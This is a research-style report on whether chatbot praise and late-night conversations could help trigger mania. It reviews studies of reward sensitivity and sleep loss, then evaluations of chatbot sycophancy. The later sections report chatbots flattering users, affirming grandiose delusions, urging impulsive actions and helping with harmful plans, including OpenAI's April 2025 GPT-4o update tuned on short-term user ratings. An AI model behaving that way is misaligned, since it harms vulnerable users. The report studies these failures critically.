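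The students played 360 rounds of a card game in which three shapes signalled a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of winning. They bet up to 23 pence a round, and an arrow then showed whether they had won or lost. Electrodes recorded a brief dip in voltage at the front of the scalp about a quarter of a second after the arrow appeared. This dip is normally larger when a result is worse than expected. It was smaller in students who scored high for proneness to hypomania than in those who scored low, after both wins and losses. Mason and colleagues conclude that people prone to hypomania experience both wins and losses as better than other people do.

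The evidence is stronger for wins than for losses. When the researchers used responses to both to predict hypomania scores, only the response to wins contributed significantly. Despite the bias, the high scorers learned the game. They placed worse bets than the others in the first 90 rounds and then caught up, although the researchers had excluded four students who never learned the odds.

If the bias extends to words, a mania-prone user might take a reply that mixes praise with a warning mainly as praise. But this experiment used arrows worth a few pence, which are very different from compliments, so it can't show whether the bias extends to words.

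### Harder tasks and less rest

Confidence matters most when it changes what people do. In a 2005 study, Johnson, Ruggero and Carver gave people an initial success and then let them choose the difficulty of their next test of hand-eye coordination. People at high risk for mania chose a harder version than people at low risk. This resembles behavior that worries clinicians, such as ordering stock for three shops after a first sale. However, failing at a harder game in a laboratory has no serious consequences.

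Most people ease off, or coast, when they are doing better than expected on a goal, which leaves time for other things. *Pushing and Coasting in Dynamic Goal Pursuit* (Fulford, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) tested the hypothesis that people with bipolar disorder coast less. It compared 12 people with bipolar I disorder who were well with 12 people with no history of mood disorder. Each person chose three goals, such as working on a project for two hours a day. Three times a day for 21 days, they rated their effort, their progress and the progress they expected next, each from 0 to 4.

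For better-than-expected progress, the model has the form

change in effort = a + b × (actual progress − expected progress)

where a is the average change when progress matches expectations and b shows how strongly people react to a surprise. The estimate of b was −0.50 for people without a mood disorder and −0.19 for people with bipolar disorder. Suppose someone expects to get "a little closer" to a goal and gets "a lot closer", which is two points better. Compared with what happens after progress that matches expectations, their effort then falls by a full point if they have no mood disorder, but by only about 0.4 points if they have bipolar disorder.

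The people with bipolar disorder also put in more effort overall, averaging 1.81 points compared with 1.18 in the comparison group, so having less effort to cut back doesn't explain why they coasted less. They also expected more progress, but exceeded their expectations by as much as the comparison group did. When progress was disappointing, the two groups did not differ significantly.

Part of the coasting may be a statistical artefact. Participants rated their effort and progress over the same few hours, so someone who worked unusually hard in the morning would tend to make good progress, then return to normal effort in the afternoon. If people with bipolar disorder worked more steadily, their effort would fall less for that reason alone. Fulford and colleagues also warn that their sample was small and that they relied on self-reports.

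Two experiments in Johnson and colleagues' review suggest that people with bipolar disorder work harder specifically when they can gain something. In one, they sorted cards faster than other people when they could earn a reward, but not otherwise. In the other, which used anagrams, they showed more brain activity associated with engagement than other people did before hard puzzles that could win them money, but not before hard puzzles that could lose them money. An AI reply that predicts wealth or fame also offers the prospect of a reward, while simple congratulations do not.

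### Very ambitious life goals

People prone to mania often have unusually large ambitions long before any particular success. Johnson and Carver measured these in 2006 with the Willingly Approached Set of Statistically Unlikely Pursuits (WASSUP), a questionnaire about goals that hardly anyone reaches, such as earning many millions of dollars or having books written about one's life. People with bipolar disorder score higher than others, and so do people who are only at risk, even after researchers adjust for current symptoms. The ambitions are therefore unlikely to be just a symptom of raised mood or a way to compensate for the damage done by the illness. Dempsey (2022) adds that people with bipolar disorder put more effort into such goals.

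GoodTherapy's *Goal Setting May Predict Bipolar Manic Episodes* reports a study by Johnson, Carver and Gotlib in which people with bipolar disorder who wanted fame and financial success more strongly had larger increases in manic symptoms over the next three months.

Because the ambitions are fairly constant, they can't explain why an episode starts when it does. Johnson and Fulford suggest that what changes is whether people think they can reach their goals. Someone may want for ten years to run a large company and do nothing about it until a small success convinces them the time has come. On this view, telling such a person that they could really do it is riskier than praising the ambition.

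High ambitions also have benefits. Johnson and colleagues note that people who set high goals do better academically, and that relatives of people with bipolar disorder tend to be more successful at work than the general population. But ambitious people may not realise how unusual their goals are. When Johnson and Fulford tried a therapy with ten people with bipolar I disorder, most were surprised to learn that others aimed lower. Most also said they relished their moments of high confidence and used them to push ahead without considering the consequences.

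### The goal dysregulation loop

Johnson combined these findings in 2005 into a theory of how mania might develop, known as the goal dysregulation model. It has five steps:

1. A person has an initial success, or their mood rises for another reason.
2. They become far more confident than the success justifies.
3. They take on bigger or more difficult goals.
4. They pursue these goals with more and more activity and don't ease off when things go well.
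5. Their manic symptoms increase.

As in the BAS theory, further successes can start the sequence again. High sensitivity to reward is not enough by itself to start an episode. Praise could act at the first step by lifting a person's mood, or at the second by raising their confidence directly.

The evidence for the links between these steps is uneven:

| Link | Main evidence | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
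| Success to confidence | Coin-toss and dice experiments | One session |
| Confidence to bigger goals | Choice of a harder task after a success | One session |
| Bigger goals to more activity | Daily reports of effort and progress | Hours to days |
| More activity to manic symptoms | Follow-up of people with bipolar I disorder | Months |

Only the last link has good prospective support. In 2001 Lozano and Johnson found that stronger engagement in goals predicted rising manic symptoms over four months in people with bipolar I disorder, after adjustment for earlier symptoms. In another study, people who strove harder for goals were more likely to develop a bipolar spectrum disorder. The life-event studies add prospective evidence that a success can lead to symptoms, but they don't show what happens in between.

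The second link is the weakest. People chose a harder task after experimenters gave them a success, but the experimenters did not raise confidence separately from success. People might choose harder tasks because they are excited or bored rather than because they feel sure of winning. This gap matters for flattery, which may raise confidence without any success.

Even in the last link, cause and effect could be partly reversed, as with life events. Clinicians often count a sudden increase in goal pursuit among the early warning signs of mania, so a person who starts four projects in a week may already be in the first days of an episode.

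### From success feedback to praise

A chatbot's praise could affect people less or more than the success feedback used in experiments. Participants have little reason to doubt feedback that looks like a measurement, such as a reaction time, but a user who knows that chatbots flatter everyone may dismiss praise as an opinion. However, experimenters usually praise a trivial performance, while a chatbot can praise a person's mind and their plans for the future. The students in the coin-toss experiment became overconfident after a minor success, and someone who is told that they are about to transform an industry could become overconfident about something larger.

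A chatbot can also repeat its praise dozens of times in a night, whereas the experiments usually gave people a single piece of good news. Repeated praise might add up, or it might lose its effect as people get used to it. In Gerstein's sample, minor everyday successes had almost no relationship with hypomanic episodes, although they mattered more for perfectionists. This is some evidence that small rewards don't simply add up.

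Many participants in these experiments were students who scored high on a questionnaire, and most high scorers never develop bipolar disorder. The patients Farmer and Fulford studied were all well. Very little of this evidence therefore concerns people whose mood is already rising, for whom a 3 a.m. conversation would matter most. Fulford and colleagues suggest, as an idea for further testing, that the tendency to ease off might shrink further or disappear as symptoms emerge. If they are right, experiments on people who are well underestimate the danger.

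The samples were mostly small. Johnson worked on several of the main studies and on the reviews that connect them, but other teams ran the coin-toss, dice and mood experiments, so the pattern is less likely to depend on one laboratory's methods.

None of the experiments brought on an episode of mania or hypomania, and ethical experimenters would not try to. This is only limited reassurance, because a few dozen people given one piece of good news would be unlikely to become manic within the hour even if praise were a trigger. A more informative study could give some people warm praise and others a neutral reply, then track their sleep, activity and spending for several days. Researchers could withdraw anyone who started sleeping less, well before an episode developed.

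## What does losing sleep add?

Losing sleep can bring on mania or hypomania in some people with bipolar disorder, and sleeping less is also an early symptom of both. If someone with the disorder chats with an AI until four in the morning, the lost sleep may be helping to cause an episode or may be a sign that one has begun. The best evidence that sleep loss is a cause comes from hospitals that kept depressed patients awake as a treatment. In one series of 206 people with bipolar depression, about one in ten became manic or hypomanic.

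### Symptom and cause

The phrase "reduced need for sleep" describes how manic people feel, not what their bodies require. *Sleep Disturbance in Bipolar Disorder*, a review for psychiatrists, cites nineteenth-century cases in which people with severe mania hardly slept and usually died.

In 1987 the psychiatrist Thomas Wehr and colleagues proposed that sleep loss is the "final common pathway" to mania. In their theory, drugs, grief, a newborn baby, shift work and long flights all bring on mania by cutting sleep. Mania then cuts sleep further, so the process sustains itself. The theory might also explain part of the effect of success on mania, since people often stay up late to finish something important or to celebrate it.

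Wehr's group described four people who developed manic or hypomanic symptoms after losing one to several nights of sleep. According to *Is SARS-CoV-2 a Risk Factor of Bipolar Disorder?*, the four included someone with no earlier psychiatric diagnosis. But case reports rarely establish whether the sleep loss or the mood change came first, because a rising mood can lead someone to travel or to take drugs that keep them awake.

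The theory also has an exception in esketamine, a depression drug that can cause insomnia. *From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State* (Park, 2026) reports that esketamine did not raise the rate of mania in people who were also taking a mood stabiliser. No study has traced the whole path from a drug, through measured changes in sleep, to a change in mood.

### Keeping people awake on purpose

Total sleep deprivation keeps a person awake for about 36 hours, from one morning until the evening of the next day. More than half of depressed patients improve after one night, but most of those who take no medication relapse as soon as they sleep. Studies of this treatment are useful for understanding mania because the doctor decides who stays awake, so a rising mood can't have caused the sleep loss.

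Estimates of how often sleep deprivation treatment leads to mania have fallen over time. According to *Sleep Disturbance in Bipolar Disorder*, 29% of people with bipolar depression in early studies became manic or hypomanic after one night without sleep, but most of those studies were not designed to detect mania. Studies with more suitable designs found a 12% risk of hypomania and a 7% risk of mania. In the series of 206 people, who had three rounds of treatment, 5.8% became hypomanic and 4.9% became manic. A third of those who became manic recovered within three to five days with sedatives at night, while the rest needed mood stabilisers or antipsychotics. *Effectiveness of Sleep Deprivation in Treating Acute Bipolar Depression as Augmentation Strategy* (Ramirez-Mahaluf, Rozas-Serri and colleagues, 2020) found a combined rate of about 4% in controlled trials, whether or not patients also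 took medication.

Some of these patients would have become manic anyway, and the trials can't show how many. Only 17 people in the trials took medication without sleep deprivation, and none became manic or hypomanic. Even if their true risk had also been 4%, there would have been about a 50% chance of seeing no cases (0.96¹⁷), so the comparison is almost uninformative. Park also notes that the rates in the series of 206 are similar to those in people taking antidepressants, and that no antidepressant clearly does worse than a placebo.

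The most dramatic result comes from nine people with rapid-cycling bipolar disorder (at least four episodes a year). After researchers kept them awake for 40 hours, eight came out of their depression and observers rated seven as manic or hypomanic. The observers knew who had stayed awake, and people with rapid cycling are not typical of people with bipolar disorder.

All these patients were depressed when they lost sleep. *Sleep Disturbance in Bipolar Disorder* reports no known studies of people who were well, and suggests that their risk might in theory be higher. The risk is also unknown for people whose mood is already slightly elevated, like many of the chatbot users this report concerns.

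### What patients remember and what monitoring finds

People with bipolar disorder remember disturbed sleep more often than any other early symptom of mania. *Sleep Disturbances in the Prodromal Phase of Mood Episodes* (Knapen, Snippe and colleagues, 2025) cites a median of 77% across studies, compared with 24% for depression. Fewer people regard lost sleep as the cause. In interviews with 3,140 people with bipolar disorder in the UK, 20% said that losing sleep had triggered an episode of high mood (25% of those with bipolar I and 11% of those with bipolar II).

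A newborn keeps parents awake whatever their mood. *Sleep and Postpartum Psychosis* describes interviews with 870 mothers with bipolar disorder. A quarter of them named sleep loss as a trigger for their episodes, and this group had more than twice the other mothers' odds of having had postpartum psychosis, a severe illness that begins soon after birth. However, the study did not measure how much the mothers slept after giving birth.

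People looking back on a manic episode may overestimate how often sleep changed first. In a drug trial that rated symptoms throughout, only 25% of people taking olanzapine and 10.5% of those taking lithium had a reduced need for sleep in the two weeks before mania returned. Increased activity and energy were a relatively strong early sign.

Studies that track sleep and mood daily find a link in some people but not others. Eleven people with rapid cycling kept sleep logs for 18 months, and eight had enough high periods to analyse. In five of the eight, mania or hypomania was less likely the day after a longer sleep. In a more varied group of 59 people, shorter sleep predicted more manic symptoms the next day for only 34% of them.

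The largest monitoring study, *The dynamic interplay between sleep and mood* (Lewis, Tilling and colleagues, 2023), asked 649 people with bipolar disorder to rate their insomnia and mood every week for 21 months. On average, worse insomnia in one week did not predict more manic symptoms in the next. However, the link was positive in people with bipolar I and weakly negative in those with bipolar II, and it was stronger in women. The study also asked about trouble sleeping, so someone who was happily awake until 4 a.m. might have reported no insomnia. Weekly ratings can also miss changes that take only a day or two.

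Knapen and colleagues avoided the first problem by measuring sleep with wrist monitors for 180 days. Only three of the people they could analyse had a manic episode. Two of the three had changes in their sleep in the fortnight beforehand, but similar changes were just as common when people were well. One of the two had an unusually long night's sleep before the episode. The researchers could not tell whether sleep or mood had changed first.

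One short night is weak evidence that mania is coming. According to *Sleep and psychiatric disorders*, a review of wrist-monitor and other prospective studies, large night-to-night differences in sleep predict relapse better than average sleep length does. A chatbot user whose bedtime shifts between midnight and 4 a.m. might be at more risk than one who always goes to bed at 2 a.m., even if both sleep the same number of hours.

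### Daily routines and the body clock

The importance of irregular sleep fits social zeitgeber theory. A zeitgeber, German for "time-giver", is a signal that keeps the body clock in step with the day. Light is the strongest, but regular meals, work and company also help. According to the theory, when events such as losing a job or crossing time zones remove or shift these signals, vulnerable people's body clocks and sleep become unstable, and an episode follows.

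Disrupted routines often come before mania. In a prospective study of 39 people with bipolar disorder, they occurred in about two-thirds of the periods leading up to manic episodes, more often than before depression or when people were well. But people who are becoming manic tend to abandon routines, so, as with the studies of success, it is unclear whether the disruption led to the mania or the reverse.

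A 2009 study by Sylvia and colleagues suggests that sleep matters more than routine in general. They followed 101 students with bipolar II disorder or cyclothymia for up to a year. Johnson and Weinberg report that events that disrupted sleep, as a baby waking every two hours would, predicted a rise in hypomanic symptoms. Events that disrupted only the students' schedules, as a new timetable might, did not.

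Sylvia's results gave only mixed support to the theory as a whole. Disruptive events predicted depression more consistently than hypomania. Life events also didn't make the students' routines less regular, which is how the theory says they lead to episodes. Johnson and Weinberg caution that the sleep finding comes from one study and needs replication.

Researchers have recently combined this theory with the one about reward. *Circadian, Reward, and Emotion Systems in Teens prospective longitudinal study* describes the combined model, in which each system can disturb the other. Suppose an investor shows interest in a reward-sensitive person's business idea. The person works through the night, skips dinner with friends and gets up at noon. This disrupts their routine, then their body clock, and manic symptoms follow. A disrupted body clock also strengthens the response to reward, so the next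 piece of good news affects them more than it would have a week earlier.

Some evidence supports each direction. *Affective Disruption From Social Rhythm and Behavioral Approach System (BAS) Sensitivities* found that people with high reward sensitivity were more likely than others to have their routines disrupted after events involving rewards. In the other direction, Park cites brain scans showing that one night without sleep increased the response to rewards and produced changes consistent with dopamine release. Dopamine is a chemical messenger involved in motivation. Mice with a faulty clock gene sleep less, are hyperactive and find sugar and cocaine more rewarding, and lithium returns them to normal. No single clock gene is known to cause mania in humans.

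The whole loop is still untested. The teenage study is designed to test it by following about 320 teenagers for three years, using wrist monitors, brain scans and saliva samples that show when the body starts producing melatonin, the hormone that signals night.

### Evening light and darkness

If a disturbed body clock contributes to mania, long dark nights might help to treat it. In one trial, hospital staff kept manic patients in darkness for 14 hours a night in addition to their usual treatment. These patients' symptoms fell faster than those of similar patients who did not have the dark nights, and they also went home sooner and needed less medication. Symptoms fell faster only when the darkness began within two weeks of the start of the episode. The patients also seemed to sleep more, but nurses estimated their sleep by watching them, which tends to overstate it.

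Orange glasses are a more practical way to simulate darkness because they block blue light, which affects the body clock most. Henriksen and colleagues randomly assigned manic inpatients to wear orange or clear glasses. According to *Interventions to reduce short-wavelength (“blue”) light exposure at night*, patients wore them from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. for seven nights, taking them off only when the lights were out. *Blue Light Blocking Treatment for the Treatment of Bipolar Disorder*, a review of this small field, calls the results promising. In *Essential Information About Chronobiology and Chronotherapy*, a consensus of 30 specialists, Crouse, Loblay and colleagues (2026) list the glasses among treatments supported by a randomised trial.

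Both trials treated people who were already manic, so neither shows that evening light makes a well person manic. The glasses' effects on sleep in the general population are also less impressive. Evening blue light suppresses melatonin and delays the body clock, but Luna-Rangel, Gonzalez-Bedolla and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of blue-light blocking glasses on actigraphic sleep outcomes*, describe trials of the glasses as inconsistent. *Blue-Light Filters in Eye Care* reports that the glasses did not improve measured sleep in healthy adults.

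### What a chatbot could add at night

None of these sleep studies recorded chatbot use, so they cannot show how much sleep people with bipolar disorder lose to it. Hourly message counts would not be enough to show this either, because a message at 3 a.m. could come from a night-shift worker, someone the conversation has kept up, or someone who was wide awake before opening the app. A useful study would combine message times with wrist-monitor data and daily mood ratings, and would check whether people had started sleeping less before they began chatting at night.

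Until then, the case against late-night chatting is based on inference. Light is probably the part of that case least specific to chatbots, because a phone gives off the same light whether its owner is talking to a chatbot or watching a film. The lamp in the room may also matter more than the phone.

Stimulation is a better reason for concern. A film ends, and most films have nothing to do with the viewer's ambitions, but a conversation about the user's own invention can lead to a night of work on it. In people with bipolar I disorder, more time spent pursuing goals is associated with more manic symptoms. If short sleep also strengthens the response to reward, praise at 3 a.m. on the third night could have more effect than the same praise on the first afternoon. This prediction follows from the combined model, but testing it requires an experiment that varies both sleep and praise.

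Chatbots don't get tired, which may matter too. A friend who listens to a business plan at midnight will eventually get tired and go home, which ends the conversation and gives a social signal that it is night. A chatbot gives no such signal unless its developer builds one in. Many chatbot replies also end with a question or an offer, such as drafting the letter to investors next. Answering takes a few seconds and brings another reply to read, so the conversation has no natural end for a person who meant to stop at midnight.

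Alternatively, the chatbot may make little difference to how much the person sleeps. Someone whose mood is rising might stay up without one, cleaning, shopping online or phoning relatives. In that case, the late conversation is a sign of the sleeplessness rather than its cause, though what the chatbot encourages during those hours could still do harm.

### Three nights until four

Suppose a user normally sleeps from midnight to seven. For three nights they chat until four and still get up at seven for work. They sleep three hours a night instead of seven, so the loss is

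3 nights × (7 − 3) hours = 12 hours

The user has slept nine hours in three nights instead of 21. They have lost twelve hours of sleep, more than the seven they would lose in one round of the treatment, a single night of total sleep deprivation. But losing twelve hours over three nights may not have the same effect as staying awake for a whole night. Partial sleep deprivation, a milder form of the treatment, is a closer match. Ramirez-Mahaluf and colleagues define it as four to five hours of sleep a night. The switch rates above come from total deprivation, so they aren't an estimate of this user's risk.

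Clinicians are wary of partial sleep loss as well. *Behavioral Treatment of Insomnia in Bipolar Disorder* (2013) raises the concern that standard insomnia therapy, which briefly restricts sleep, could bring on manic symptoms. It also reports that regular bedtimes and wake times often helped on their own.

The argument that the chatbot contributed to an episode has five steps, and they do not have equal support.

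| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The chatbot keeps the user up until four | Inference; a rising mood could have done so |
| The user loses 12 hours of sleep | Arithmetic, if they fall asleep at once and do not nap |
| The lost sleep raises manic symptoms | Experiments on depressed patients who lost whole nights, and mixed results from daily monitoring |
| The symptoms cut sleep further | An established symptom of mania; the self-sustaining loop is a theory |
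| Praise during the night adds to the effect | Inference from separate studies of reward and of sleep |

The third step also depends heavily on who the user is. Most people who sleep a total of nine hours over three nights become tired and irritable, then catch up on sleep. Park observes that mania is rare even though sleep loss is very common.

Whether the user is tired during the day helps to separate the possibilities, since feeling rested after such short nights may already be a symptom. *A Retrospective Examination of Sleep Disturbance across the Course of Bipolar Disorder* found that people reported a reduced need for sleep mostly during mood episodes, and insomnia more often between them. Neither the number of hours slept nor the times on the messages show whether the user feels tired or rested.

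## How readily do chatbots affirm expansive users?

Chatbots often affirm users who make grandiose or delusional claims, though some models released in 2026 do this much less than the models most people used in 2025. The evidence comes from OpenAI's account of a failed update, the chat logs of people who came to harm, and tests with scripted or simulated users. Most of the tests involve delusions, so they provide little evidence about how chatbots reply to someone who is elated and barely sleeping but not delusional.

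### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Urging impulsive actions is probably the most dangerous of these behaviours for someone whose mood is rising.

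The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation published a few days earlier, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". An excited user may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that calls their plan brilliant, long before they find out whether the plan works.

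OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. It did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

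OpenAI withdrew only the update, so ChatGPT went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o. By late August, according to the preprint *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default for paying users, who could still use the older model.

Complaints about flattery continued after the withdrawal. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected posts from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit between July and December 2025 for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. One user complained that GPT-4o had led people to think they were the next genius. Another thought the April version had been objective and later versions flattered users. By a rough keyword count, about 0.26% of users raised concerns about inflated self-importance. That figure doesn't measure how common the problem is, because people who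 believe the praise have no reason to complain.

### Chat logs from people who came to harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* gives the most detailed account of what chatbots wrote to people in trouble. The researchers analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people's chat logs. Some of these people had responded to a survey for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusions. Because they selected for harm, their percentages describe conversations that went badly, not how often chatbots flatter users in general.

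The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message. They then had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each message with the three before it and score how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of at least seven counted as a match. The researchers checked 560 messages by hand, and the model agreed with the majority of human coders 77.9% of the time. After correction for chance, it agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another.

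The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, summarised the user's own words back to them in 36.3%, and claimed that other people admired the user, or soon would, in 3.6%. The paper gives the share of chatbot messages with any form of sycophancy as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, so the chatbots were probably not just responding to delusional messages when they made grand statements.

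Conversations tended to last longer after messages that ascribed grand significance. The researchers estimated how many messages remained after each kind of message, adjusting for how far the conversation had already gone. Grand significance was among the seven codes with the strongest links to longer conversations. The link was especially strong for romantic messages, after which conversations lasted more than twice as long. The study doesn't establish whether praise kept people talking, because someone full of energy and ideas might both draw more extravagant replies and keep writing for longer.

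About half of the participants had pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, which resemble the grand projects of mania. But none of the 28 codes covers elated mood or lack of sleep, so the study can't show how many of these people were manic. Where the researchers could identify the model, most conversations were with GPT-4o and about one in eight were with GPT-5.

### Replies to delusional statements

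Chat logs from people who came to harm have no comparison group, but a controlled test can compare replies to delusional and ordinary messages. In a study published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026, Elaine Shen and colleagues wrote 79 prompts containing psychotic symptoms and paired each with an ordinary prompt of similar length and wording. In August 2025, they gave all 158 prompts to three versions of ChatGPT: GPT-5 Auto, GPT-4o and the free version. Two clinicians rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

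All three versions did worse on the psychotic prompts. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports that the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high for psychotic prompts as for ordinary ones with the free version, and nine times as high with GPT-5 Auto. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so these figures do not mean that bad replies were 43 or nine times as common. Suppose 5% of replies to ordinary prompts were less than fully appropriate. The odds would be 5/95, or about 0.053. Odds 43 times as high would be 2.26, meaning that 69% of replies to psychotic prompts would be less than fully appropriate. With odds nine times as high, 32% would be.

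The size of the effect is uncertain. PsyPost's *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* gives a lower figure for the free version. The JAMA Network press release *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that the confidence intervals for the three versions overlapped, although GPT-5 did better than the free version in a direct comparison. The prompts are also only partly relevant to mania. In the study's dataset, which has the same title, 15 of the 79 prompts expressed grandiose ideas, and the headline results combine these with prompts about hallucinations, paranoia and disorganised speech.

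Single replies also don't show how a long conversation builds up gradually. For *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues wrote 16 scripts in which a user's delusion grows over 12 messages and ends in a plan that could cause harm. They ran each script with eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of Gemini 2.5. Another model scored each reply zero for challenging the delusion, one for carrying on without confirming or denying it, and two for endorsing or elaborating it.

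Grandiose and messianic delusions received the most affirmation, with an average score of 1.13, compared with 0.74 for romantic delusions and 0.66 for delusions about hidden messages or connections. Models that confirmed delusions also tended to help with the harmful plans that followed. They did worse when the user disguised the plan as an ordinary request, and were less likely to suggest getting help when the danger was financial ruin than when it was suicide. Someone who asks for help moving the family savings into a new company, without mentioning their mission to save the world, might therefore get help without a warning. The models' average scores ranged from 0.26 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5 at 0.42.

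Researchers disagree on what makes a good reply to a delusion, so the same reply could pass one study's test and fail another's. Au Yeung and colleagues gave their best score to replies that challenge the belief. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, consulted psychologists and psychiatrists and counted a challenge as a fault, because it may lead the person to look for more evidence for the belief.

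Reese and colleagues were mainly testing whether a language model can grade replies as clinicians would want. They collected single replies from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 to 16 descriptions of delusions or hallucinations, and graded them on seven yes-or-no criteria. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best automated grader agreed with the human consensus at 0.75, compared with 0.80 between two human raters working separately. This makes large automated tests of how chatbots respond to delusions more credible. But the criteria are about whether a reply validates a delusion or hallucination, so researchers would need to change them for a user who has neither.

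### Have newer models improved?

A test that replays the harmful conversations to newer models suggests a large improvement at OpenAI and uneven progress elsewhere. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 excerpts, most about 20 messages long, from the logs of 18 people in the chat-log study. After each user message, the tested model received the conversation so far and wrote the next reply. The test then returned to the original transcript for the next message, so the new reply never changed the conversation. Another model judged whether each reply showed behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or ascribing grand significance.

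| Model | Replies with delusional content | Sycophantic replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | about 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | about 21% |

The researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbots had behaved badly, so those replies are a poor baseline. Even GPT-4o did much better when it answered the same messages again, and its new replies are a fairer baseline for GPT-5.4. Delusional content was more than two-thirds lower in GPT-5.4's replies than in GPT-4o's new ones, while sycophancy was about 40% lower, back to the level of the older GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI therefore seems to have made more progress in reducing delusional content than sycophancy, which may matter more for users who are elated but not deluded.

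Some recent models from other companies did worse than GPT-5.4. Without extended reasoning, xAI's Grok 4.20 produced delusional content in about 70% of replies. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed a personal bond with the user in 27.0% of replies, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A low sycophancy score can also be misleading. Qwen3.5-9B was the least sycophantic model tested, but when users talked about suicide or violence, it discouraged harm in only 5.0% of replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

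After adjustment for the content of earlier replies, adding 100 messages of history raised delusional content in GPT-5.4's replies by about four percentage points but had no clear effect on sycophancy. This suggests that, as a conversation gets longer, a chatbot may become more likely to accept a strange premise without flattering the user more.

These results may not match how the models behave in normal use. The models had to continue a conversation that another chatbot had already steered towards delusion, which they might never have done themselves. But the researchers left out features such as stored memories, which may increase sycophancy. Developers have since released newer models, so even the GPT-5.4 results do not describe the latest chatbots.

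*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), by Peter Kirgis and colleagues, also suggests that a chatbot can reinforce delusions less and still flatter users. Across more than 1,000 exchanges with simulated users, GPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o did and was better at referring people to outside help. But it remained sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

Progress can also reverse from one generation to the next. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) sent 350 manipulative prompts to eight versions of Google's Gemini and scored single replies for sycophancy from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 was clearly more sycophantic than Gemini 2.0. The least sycophantic version of Gemini 3.0 averaged 1.42, almost the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.43.

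Demands for praise of the user's intelligence or abilities drew the most sycophancy, with replies averaging 3.27, compared with 1.72 for requests to help with something unethical. A short instruction to put truth before agreement cut the average for praise-seeking prompts to 1.28, and in most versions it worked better than a longer, step-by-step procedure. This suggests that developers could reduce flattery easily. However, the model is instructed to challenge false premises, and an elated person's message may contain none.

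Keough's scores are less certain than the sample of 8,830 replies might suggest. The main judge was itself a version of Gemini 3.0, although a model from another company rated the replies slightly less sycophantic on average. The five people who checked some of the scores were Keough, three relatives and one other person from the same circle. The comparison between kinds of prompt is probably more reliable than any single average.

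### Differences between the app and the model

Researchers usually test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software use a model directly, rather than through the apps people have on their phones. An app may add its own instructions, safety filters and memories of earlier conversations, so the same model can reply differently there.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared the two access modes using descriptions of personal conflicts from Reddit. They measured whether a model validated the user, softened its criticism, accepted the user's framing of events, or took the user's side whichever party to the conflict the user was. Three of the four chatbots were more sycophantic in the app.

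| Chatbot | Sycophancy in the app | Sycophancy through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

ChatGPT accepted the user's framing about 30 percentage points more often in the app, its largest difference on any measure. A manic user may describe worried relatives as jealous or small-minded, and a chatbot that accepts this description may discount the relatives' concerns.

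Tests through an API may not always underestimate flattery. According to Klem and Peters, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o praised simulated users more intensely through the API than in ChatGPT, and that GPT-5 did so about equally in both. The two studies used different models and different definitions of sycophancy. Klem and Peters counted softened criticism and emotional validation as sycophancy, though both can be good manners. They also started a new conversation for each prompt and included no delusional or manic users, so it is unknown how large the gap would be in a long conversation with someone who is unwell.

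### Elation without delusions

Few tests include mania. Reese and colleagues mention two earlier sets of prompts that covered it among other psychiatric problems, but both assessed single replies. Kirgis and colleagues included a simulated user in the early stages of mania. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports the only systematic test with longer conversations, which simulated mania separately from psychosis.

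| Test | What the user presents | Conversation | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
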